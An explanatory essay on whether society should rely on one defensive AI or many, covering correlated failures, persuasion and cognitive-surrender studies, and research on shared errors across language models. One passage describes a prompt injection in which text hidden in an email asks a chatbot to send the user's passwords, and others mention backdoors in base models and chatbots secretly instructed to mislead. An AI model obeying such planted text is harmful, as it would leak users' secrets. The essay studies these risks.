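People don't compete for a detector's verdicts, so the model applies to defensive AI only when one person's discovery helps everyone. Suppose a newspaper publishes a warning whenever any detector flags a new fraud. Two independent detectors that each catch half of new frauds will lead to warnings about 75% of them, and ten will lead to warnings about 99.9%. If everyone instead uses one detector that catches 70%, the newspaper will warn about only 70%. But individuals don't have much reason to choose a weaker detector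 for the sake of strangers, so a government or charity that wanted the extra warnings might have to pay for them.

More detectors also mean more false alarms. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a related result by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who modelled hiring by many independent firms. In that model, a candidate gets a job if at least one firm scores them highly enough. As the number of firms grows, only the best candidates get jobs if very large scoring errors are rare enough. If they are common, the outcome becomes no better than a lottery, because almost anyone can get a high score from some firm. Similarly, if a newspaper trusted every alarm from a thousand erratic detectors, almost anything could set off at least one of them.

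### Testing unfamiliar ideas

A shared system can also stop people from learning that it is wrong. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most compelling objection to monoculture. To test it, they simulated 1,000 people choosing one at a time between two options, each with its own hidden chance of success. Everyone could see the results of a few initial trials of both options. Each person picked the option with the better record so far, and the result became part of the record for the next person.

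In the monoculture, each person saw the results of everyone before them. In the polyculture, people belonged to separate groups and saw only the initial trials and their own group's results. An observer then pooled the results from all the groups and checked whether the better option had the better record. The observer got this wrong less often with separate groups, and the error rate fell as the number of groups rose.

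People who always choose what looks best may give up on a good option after a run of bad luck. Suppose option A works 60% of the time and option B 50%, and that in five initial trials of each, A succeeded three times and B twice. The first people to arrive therefore choose A. There is a 6.4% chance that it fails for the first three, lowering its record to three successes in eight, or 37.5%. B's record is still 40%, so the next person chooses B. If B's record never falls below 37.5%, nobody tries A again. With five separate groups, the chance that all five start with the same three failures is about one in a million. As long as one group sticks with A, an observer of all five groups will see plenty of results for it.

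Hedden and Raghavan proved that separate groups always have this advantage if the sequence of people is long enough. If each group has probability *w* of settling permanently on the worse option, the chance that all *k* groups do so is *w* to the power *k*. But the groups share the initial trials, and misleading trials can push all of them the same way. Suppose the initial trials are badly misleading one time in ten, and *w* is 90% in those cases and 10% otherwise. A single group then settles on the worse option 18% of the time. With five groups, all of them do so about 6% of the time, which is a third of the risk with one group but about 300 times what it would be if their failures were unrelated.

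Relying on one AI assistant could also keep a mistaken judgment about an unfamiliar idea from being corrected. If the first trials of a new way to teach reading went badly by chance, a shared assistant might advise every school against it, and no school would then produce the results that could correct the advice. With several assistants, some schools might still try the method, but only if the assistants reached different conclusions from the early trials. Having more assistants would help little if they all relied on the same discouraging article.

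Splitting people into separate groups doesn't directly help the average person, because each group is about as likely as a single large one to settle on the worse option and has fewer results to learn from. The benefit comes when someone compares the groups and tells each what the others found. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from simulations of scientific communities. Limited communication could stop scientists from abandoning a good theory too early, but if they also held very strong initial opinions, they might never agree on the better theory. Separating chatbot users into groups could likewise preserve useful or dangerous ideas.

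Hedden and Raghavan also give reasons to expect less harm in practice. Google and Netflix deliberately show some people results they don't expect to be the best, to learn from the response. Even without these experiments, differences in taste may lead people to try enough options, and a few risk-takers can produce enough information for everyone else. But these safeguards may be weaker for personal advice. Hedden and Raghavan expect an assistant that helps someone buy a car to recommend whatever looks best now, because nobody wants a worse car just so later buyers can learn from it.

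They also ran a hiring version with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. Because two firms can't hire the same person in the same round, even firms that share all their opinions have to try a range of candidates. Polyculture still did better than an ordinary monoculture, although an ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information produced the best hires.

### Bacteria with varied immunity

An experiment on bacteria offers direct evidence that a mixed population can stop an attacker from adapting (Stineke van Houte and colleagues, *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, *Nature*, 2016). Many bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of viral DNA and uses them to recognise and cut up the same virus later. A virus can escape if a small mutation changes the piece that a bacterium recognises.

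Van Houte and colleagues took strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that were all immune to the same virus but recognised different pieces of its DNA. They grew some populations from a single strain and others from equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48 strains, then exposed them to the virus. In uniform populations, the virus could evolve to overcome the bacteria's immunity and survive. In the most diverse populations, it failed to do so and quickly died out. Since each strain could resist the original virus on its own, the mixtures' advantage didn't come from having stronger bacteria.

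Mixed populations resist a virus better than uniform ones because a mutation that defeats one strain is of little use against the others. Suppose a mutant virus kills a cell and releases 20 copies of itself, each of which enters another cell. In a uniform population, all 20 can reproduce. In a mixture of 48 strains, on average fewer than one copy enters a cell it can infect, so the mutant dies out. With six strains, about three copies succeed and the infection grows. A little diversity may therefore slow an attacker without stopping it.

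False stories can spread in a similar way. Suppose that a story gets past one detector, and that everyone who believes it passes it on to five people. If everyone uses that detector, one believer leads to five more, then 25, then 125. If ten detectors have equal shares and people share stories at random, only one in ten recipients gets no warning. Each believer then convinces half a person on average, so about two people believe the story in total. Diversity here reduces the average number of victims as well as the chance of a disaster. It doesn't reduce the average when a fraudster writes to everybody directly, because that fraud doesn't need its victims to pass it on.

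However, people don't share stories at random. If friends tend to use the same chatbot, a false story that it fails to catch can still spread quickly among them. This matters for politics because Republicans and Democrats on X already differ in which chatbot they ask for fact-checks.

The analogy with bacteria has other limits. Viruses mutate at random, while a fraudster can study several detectors and write a different message for each one's users. Diversity also had no drawback in the experiment, because every strain began fully immune to the virus, whereas a society that wants fifty providers may have to accept some poor ones. And the 48 strains all relied on the same CRISPR machinery. Some viruses make proteins that disable this machinery, which defeats the immunity of every strain that depends on it, whatever piece of DNA the strain recognises. Van Houte and colleagues suggested that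 viruses evolved these proteins because diversity had made simple mutations so ineffective. By the same logic, spreading people over many detectors would give attackers more reason to look for flaws the detectors share.

### Who controls the defence

Even a system that made no mistakes would give its owner power over what people believe. This concern is central to the argument for decentralised defence made by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* calls for faster work on technologies that help people protect themselves without putting a central authority in charge. The "d" in "d/acc", his name for this approach, can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

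Buterin worries that fear of dangerous AI could lead people to accept control of it by one company, government or international body. In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would rather see one such group monopolise advanced AI or see it delayed by ten years. A majority chose the delay in every poll. His followers aren't typical of the public, but the polls suggest that some people with a strong interest in technology would accept a ten-year delay to avoid a monopoly.

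Defensive AI has to decide what counts as manipulation, so a government that wanted to bury a corruption story could press a dominant provider to label it unreliable. Suppose that any provider has an 80% chance of giving in. If there are ten providers and they decide independently, all of them give in only about 11% of the time. The rest of the time, users of at least one provider can still read that the story is sound.

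The providers' decisions may not be independent, though. A national law binds every company in the country, so protection against a government requires some providers outside its reach. Small companies may also give in to a government sooner because they can't afford a long court case. One investor could own several brands that look like rivals. Having more providers also makes it easier for a dishonest one to join them. If fifty providers had equal shares, a hostile state that secretly ran one of them could mislead 2% of the population, and that provider might attract the people most likely to believe it.

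Buterin's favourite example of a tool for judging claims is Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. The company publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can check the results. Many people share control over the judgements, but Community Notes is one system rather than a set of competing providers, so everyone on the platform depends on the same algorithm. A mistake in that algorithm, or a large group of users who pretended to disagree with one another, could affect all the notes.

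### A separate model for each person

The most diverse arrangement would give every person a different model. *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, proposes something close to this. Unlike Forethought's guardian angel, Gwern's would be a language model trained to imitate one person's values, preferences and personality. It could then act for that person and screen all their incoming messages for scams and propaganda.

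Gwern got the idea of a guardian model partly from a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams and had her daughter screen all her calls. Gwern expects AI to put most people in the great-aunt's position within a few years. The daughter could help because she knew her mother and was on her side. A guardian model would learn to do the same from its owner's emails, chat logs and other writing. When unsure what its owner wanted, it would ask, then train on the answer so that it didn't have to ask again.

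Gwern also thinks such a model would be harder to hijack. An ordinary chatbot serves anyone, for any purpose, and can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone has hidden in an email. If an attacker hides a request for the user's passwords there, the chatbot may send them. A model trained to be one particular person would treat the email as something that person was reading, and would have no more reason to obey it than the person would. Gwern presents this as speculation. An attacker might change tactics, for instance by sending text that looked like new information about the owner's wishes.

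Personal training could also make attacks harder to reuse. An attack that works on a standard chatbot can work again on any copy until the provider changes the model. A guardian model could learn from the first attack and resist the next one. But other guardians would not benefit unless it had some way to share what it learned, so a fraudster could move on to the next person.

The main objection is that the models wouldn't really be separate. Gwern's prototype would be an off-the-shelf language model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, trained further on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing. Other guardians would probably be built the same way, and each would keep any blind spots or backdoors in its base model that further training failed to remove.

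Suppose a million people have guardians that each miss 1% of manipulative messages. Half of these misses come from flaws in a common base model, and the other half arise independently from differences in personal training. One message in 200 would then fool all million people, while most others would fool about 5,000, scattered across the population. Personal training would not prevent the joint failures, because they come entirely from the base model.

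A guardian may also share its owner's weaknesses. Someone inclined to believe a certain kind of conspiracy theory could end up with a model with the same bias. Suppose a person falls for 10% of manipulative messages and their guardian misses 10%. Both fail on 1% of the messages if their errors are independent, but on 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The models would differ from one another, but each would be weakest where its owner most needed help. Gwern wants guardians to be free of outside attempts to influence their owners. This would protect people from a provider's bias but could leave their own biases in place.

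The plan also brings back a central provider. Gwern doubts that most people want to run their own servers and thinks a start-up should host the guardians, at first for customers who can pay more than $1,000 a month. Encrypted connections and tamper-proof hardware are meant to stop the company or an intruder from reading personal data. But the company would still supply the software and the base-model upgrades, and a fault in either could reach every customer.

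The company could reduce this risk by building its guardians on several base models from different developers. But a million guardians built on five base models would inherit only five sets of flaws between them, and those sets would overlap if the developers trained their models on much of the same data.

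## The case for relying less on any AI

A flaw in a model harms a population only if people act on the model's mistakes. Some critics therefore worry less about the number of providers than about how much people let AI judge for them. People who still evaluate claims themselves have a second defence, however many providers there are.

In the earlier example, 10 million people share a detector that misses 1% of manipulative messages. We can also assume that people judging for themselves fall for 30% of such messages, and that they find the ones the detector misses no harder to spot than the rest.

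| What people do | Victims of a message the detector misses | Average victims per message |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the detector's verdict | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Use the detector and their own judgement | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Ignore the detector | 3 million | 3 million |

Ignoring a good detector prevents the rare disaster but causes far more harm on ordinary days. Most advocates of relying less on AI want something closer to the second row, although people who apply two checks also reject more genuine messages. Much of the evidence for their view suggests that people struggle to keep using their own judgement once an AI has given them an answer.

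### Belief offloading

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside the head to save mental effort, such as a phone that stores passwords. Belief offloading is a special case, and Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for it. The person must adopt a belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote, then reason or act on it, and
 keep doing so in other situations. An episode can meet these conditions to varying degrees.

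In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually starts to identify with a "posh" crowd, though their own values would have led them to the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had instead compared the two shops' prices and quality, it would have done only the search and left the choice to the newcomer.

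Guingrich and colleagues call this second arrangement delegation. A voter who asks a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decides has delegated the research, while a voter who supports the policy because the chatbot's answer favors it has offloaded the belief. Delegation lets the voter spot a bad argument, but not a good one that the chatbot left out.

The paper also distinguishes between beliefs that people take directly from an AI and beliefs that follow indirectly. Someone might accept a chatbot's view of which news outlets are reliable and then believe whatever those outlets report. One error about an outlet could produce hundreds of false beliefs, and correcting the chatbot would not remove them. This can matter even if not everyone offloads beliefs to an AI, because people influence their friends. The paper is conceptual, with no experiment, and leaves open the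 size and even the direction of these effects.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which AI could make whole societies worse at forming accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (leaving thinking to AI), and feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and narrow the range of ideas. Its 30 authors, who include Kellin Pelrine and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, expect each of these problems to make the others worse. For example, people who have stopped checking claims should be easier to persuade.

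### Persuasion and slanted suggestions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far chatbots can shift political views when instructed to try. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The discussions moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no such discussion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. When they contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

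Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so a slanted chatbot could shift the views of millions of people with much the same script, without knowing anything about them. Supplying facts worked much better. Models told to give plenty of information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to persuade. But in the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. This is awkward for defensive AI, because its job is to supply facts about disputed claims, and users can't easily tell a slanted selection of facts from a fair one.

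Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, pitted AI against elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success, yet AI moved people 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A provider could presumably make its chatbot less influential by making its answers shorter and slower, but it might lose customers to faster rivals.

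In both sets of experiments, the models' task was to persuade, and the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and Tappin's team doubts that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions outside a survey. A defensive AI with a slight bias might have much less effect per conversation, though people could consult it every day for years.

A model can also change opinions without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey.

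*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea again in two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Participants' views again moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (Liu, 2026) reports that the influence of biased autocomplete still showed in surveys weeks later.

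*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though its evidence isn't strictly causal. It describes how AI suggestions draw writers' attention while they are still working out what to say. The writers then put the AI's framing into their own words and support it with their own experiences, so it no longer feels like someone else's opinion.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that participants' views shifted whether the researchers told them about the AI's bias before they wrote, afterwards or not at all. A label such as "AI can make mistakes" may therefore not keep people using their own judgement. Checking may not protect them either, because people are unlikely to check an opinion they think is their own.

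### Wrong answers and lost practice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments. Many participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone on puzzles it got right, and 15 points lower on puzzles it got wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own.

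By these figures, a chatbot would improve people's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. One that was right 99% of the time would add 24.6 points. If only the average matters, the experiment is a good argument for using accurate chatbots. But everyone who used that chatbot would tend to get the same 1% of questions wrong. They might also follow its errors more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did, because people who rarely see a chatbot fail have little reason to stay alert.

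Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though its answers were wrong about half the time. Confident people are less likely to seek a second opinion. People who trusted AI most were the most likely to follow its errors, while those who enjoyed hard thinking followed them less often.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that these people were far more likely to reject bad advice, although wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their scores. Few users of defensive AI get such quick feedback. Someone who is told that a false story is true may never find out, and on questions of value there may be no agreed answer to check the AI's against.

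People can also pick up an AI's bias through repeated exposure to it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. Their own judgements became more biased over the course of the experiment.

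People who let AI do their thinking may also become worse at it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which had the answers, and another group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped more, while the other group solved 74%.

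Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second trial avoided this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which chance still would not easily explain, but the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

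The harm seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second trial, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways.

Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, so these trials can't show what years of use would do. They also tested people on fractions, which are not much like propaganda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that frequent AI users tend to do worse on tests of critical thinking, but this could be because weaker thinkers use AI more. The paper therefore calls for controlled, long-term studies.

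If people's skill at spotting manipulation does fade, nobody will notice while their shared detector works, but they will have a weaker defence when it fails. Suppose that years of relying on the detector raise the share of manipulative messages that the 10 million people fall for on their own from 30% to 50%. A message that got past the detector would then fool 5 million of them instead of 3 million, even if they all used their own judgement.

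### A narrower range of claims

Heavy reliance on AI could also reduce the variety of information people see. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 language models with a Google search. They gave the models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing.

They measured variety with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

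*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A model that made two different claims equally often would score 2, while a model that made one of them 90% of the time would score about 1.4.

GPT-5, the best model, had an average diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results. GPT-5's answers were therefore about 16% less diverse than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says they were 18.7% less diverse, but that figure is how much more diverse the search results were than GPT-5's answers. The true gap may be larger, because the method tends to understate the diversity of the search results.

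This gap is modest, and more variety doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. Forty web pages may contain more false claims than a chatbot's answers, as well as more true ones. Few people read forty pages on a topic, and if everyone reads only the first result, a search engine can produce a monoculture too.

Wright and colleagues also found that diversity had risen over about three years in every family of models except Qwen, and that models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages. But larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat it more. If so, moving everyone to the biggest models might make people's information more accurate on average but also more alike.

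### What people would lose

People who don't use AI make shared mistakes too. Each puzzle that Shaw and Nave used has an obvious answer that is wrong, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 31% with faulty advice, which implies that people working alone got only about 46% of the puzzles right. An AI that people trusted could have corrected an error that most of them shared.

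AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model answered that evidence point by point. The effect had not faded two months later. A society that told people to ignore chatbots would lose this benefit, and conspiracy theories are among the shared errors that people have had the most trouble arguing each other out of.

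The same ability can also do harm. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. *AI Epistemic Risks*, which all three researchers on the *Science* study also signed, suggests that AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs but won't do so by default.

People who rely less on AI may rely on other people instead of thinking independently. Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about vaccines is more likely to ask a friend or watch a video than to read the medical trials. If the friend and the video are less accurate than the chatbot, relying less on AI makes that person worse informed. The population's errors become less alike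 only if people turn to different sources from one another.

Researchers also disagree about how much influence AI has outside experiments. Skilled forecasters have not detectably picked up AI models' errors. Liu reports that the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi sees new cultures emerging on a small scale even as globalisation makes some things more uniform. Liu also reports that some people now avoid words that sound like AI, though this doesn't protect them from a chatbot's factual errors.

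### Keeping human judgement in use

Relying less on AI would mean changing when and how people consult it. One recommendation is that they regularly practice without it. A bank could have its fraud staff judge a sample of messages before they see the detector's verdict, then show them how they did. The staff would get the kind of quick feedback that helped people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and the bank would learn whether they were losing their skill. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to cope without AI.

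AI could provide some of the practice itself by asking questions before it answers. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) argues that an AI can strengthen students' judgement by asking them to justify their views, but can weaken it by giving them finished answers. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which GPT-4 made high-school students worse at later maths problems, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. However, most people who ask whether a message is a scam only want an answer.

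Another recommendation is for answers to show their sources and reasoning. *AI for epistemics* suggests that AI could trace where a claim came from, work out which other claims it depends on and collect the best arguments on each side. Such tools would let people delegate the research but still decide for themselves what to believe. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends offering several options instead of one, making AI help optional, and adding some friction so that people have to engage before they reach a conclusion.

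Sources help only if someone opens them, and a biased system can cite real documents while leaving out those that contradict its answer. But not every user has to check. If one reader in a thousand follows the links, an answer that a million people see will get a thousand checks, and any of those readers can report a problem. This works for a public claim that many people ask about, but not for a private message that only one person receives.

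The last recommendation is to keep institutions that can establish facts without AI. A reporter can phone a witness, an election office can recount paper ballots, and a court can examine the original document. Maintaining this capacity may be much cheaper than asking the whole public to be vigilant. If 10 million people each spent ten extra minutes a day checking claims, they would spend about 600 million hours a year, worth $12 billion at $20 an hour. A thousand professional checkers at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year.

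The checkers couldn't look at everything, and people would have to trust them enough to listen. The checkers would also have to work, at least some of the time, without the AI that everyone else uses. A newsroom that asked the same chatbot as its readers would probably make the same mistake, and readers who saw the newsroom agree with the chatbot would become more confident in a false answer.

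## How alike are the errors of different AI models?

A newsroom can check the chatbot its readers use against another company's, but this helps only if the two chatbots make different mistakes. The argument for having many AI providers depends on the same condition, which engineers tested on ordinary software long before anyone could test it on chatbots.

### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, some engineers tried to make critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority output. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two separately written programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

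Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

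Many of these joint failures came from the same misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others considered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points form a straight line. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

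Programs can fail together even when their writers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the theory. Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure, and each program fails on one in ten of the rest, independently of the other programs. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Any two fail together on 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% you would get by multiplying their failure rates. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to teams that use different methods and shows that their programs are less likely to fail together.

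### Shared wrong answers

The developers of today's AI models have more in common than those 27 students, since they train similar networks on much of the same internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

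Kim and colleagues also looked at which models were most alike. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than coming from the same company, which raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points. By their fitted equation, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, while two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate do so on 74%. If so, the most accurate models available for a second opinion are also among the least independent. The same comparison on the Hugging Face leaderboard gives a smaller rise, from 40% to 45%.

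The 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both models get the same question wrong. It also has no equivalent for scam detectors, which have only two possible verdicts, so two detectors that both miss a scam have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for detectors is how often they miss the same message.

Guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 75% of those who err and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two unrelated models that both err would then agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the figure on Helm. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two perfect models would each score 97% and give the same answers to the questions marked wrong.

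Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for the fact that some wrong answers tempt many models. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions, five times over. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a question were to match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the average pair still scored about 0.14, well below what a comparison with guessing suggests. Some of that agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others, since the calculation assumes that each model is equally likely to err on every question in a set.

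The researchers mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts, much as a computer zips files. Compressing two answers together saves more space when they share many patterns. The pairs with the most different patterns scored 0.086 for shared failure, and the most similar pairs scored 0.167. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared failure. A bank choosing a second scam detector could run a similar test without access to either model's weights, though this would only improve its odds of finding one that fails independently.

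Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree often because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

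Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, the same trend that Kim and colleagues found. Developers releasing several versions of one model can't explain this result, because all the comparisons were between different developers' models.

Similarity also affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate the graded models were. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A provider that audits its detector with a similar model could therefore overestimate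 how well the detector works.

Getting the same answer repeatedly from one AI model is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions, with each model answering every question 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In an exploratory check, two Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance. Someone who asks one chatbot twice and then asks a rival may therefore get the same wrong answer each time.

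*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but it was rare for all of them to give the same person a bad result. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions, so people who word their questions differently may not get all the same errors from a chatbot.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants. Every firm interviewed its top quarter, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. But some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, and good models should all rank them low.

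### Hard questions and hidden similarity

All these studies measure models' agreement against the agreement expected from unrelated models, so researchers have to decide what unrelated models would look like. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed that this decision can change the result completely. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study.

Jo and colleagues began by reanalysing the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability *θ* and each question an easiness *d*, and then estimates the chance of a correct answer:

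P(correct) = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers subtracted this prediction from each model's actual performance and checked whether the remainders were correlated across models. The models looked strongly alike when the researchers treated all questions as equally hard, but most of the excess agreement disappeared when they let difficulty vary. Some pairs were then slightly less alike than independent models would be. Much of the apparent similarity could therefore come from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones.

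This doesn't settle the matter, because the method can miss similarity when all the models analyzed are alike. In their next experiment, the researchers applied it to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training data, and found almost no similarity. The similarity among these models appeared only when they added other companies' models to the analysis. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, which are programs that make predictions by combining many decision trees. The forests, trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, looked independent until the researchers added 17 programs of other types and 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random.

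The method goes wrong because it has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. Ten exact copies of one model would all be right or all be wrong on each question. The method would rate the questions they got right as extremely easy and the ones they got wrong as extremely hard. Those ratings would predict every result and leave nothing unexplained to compare, so the ten copies would look like independent models.

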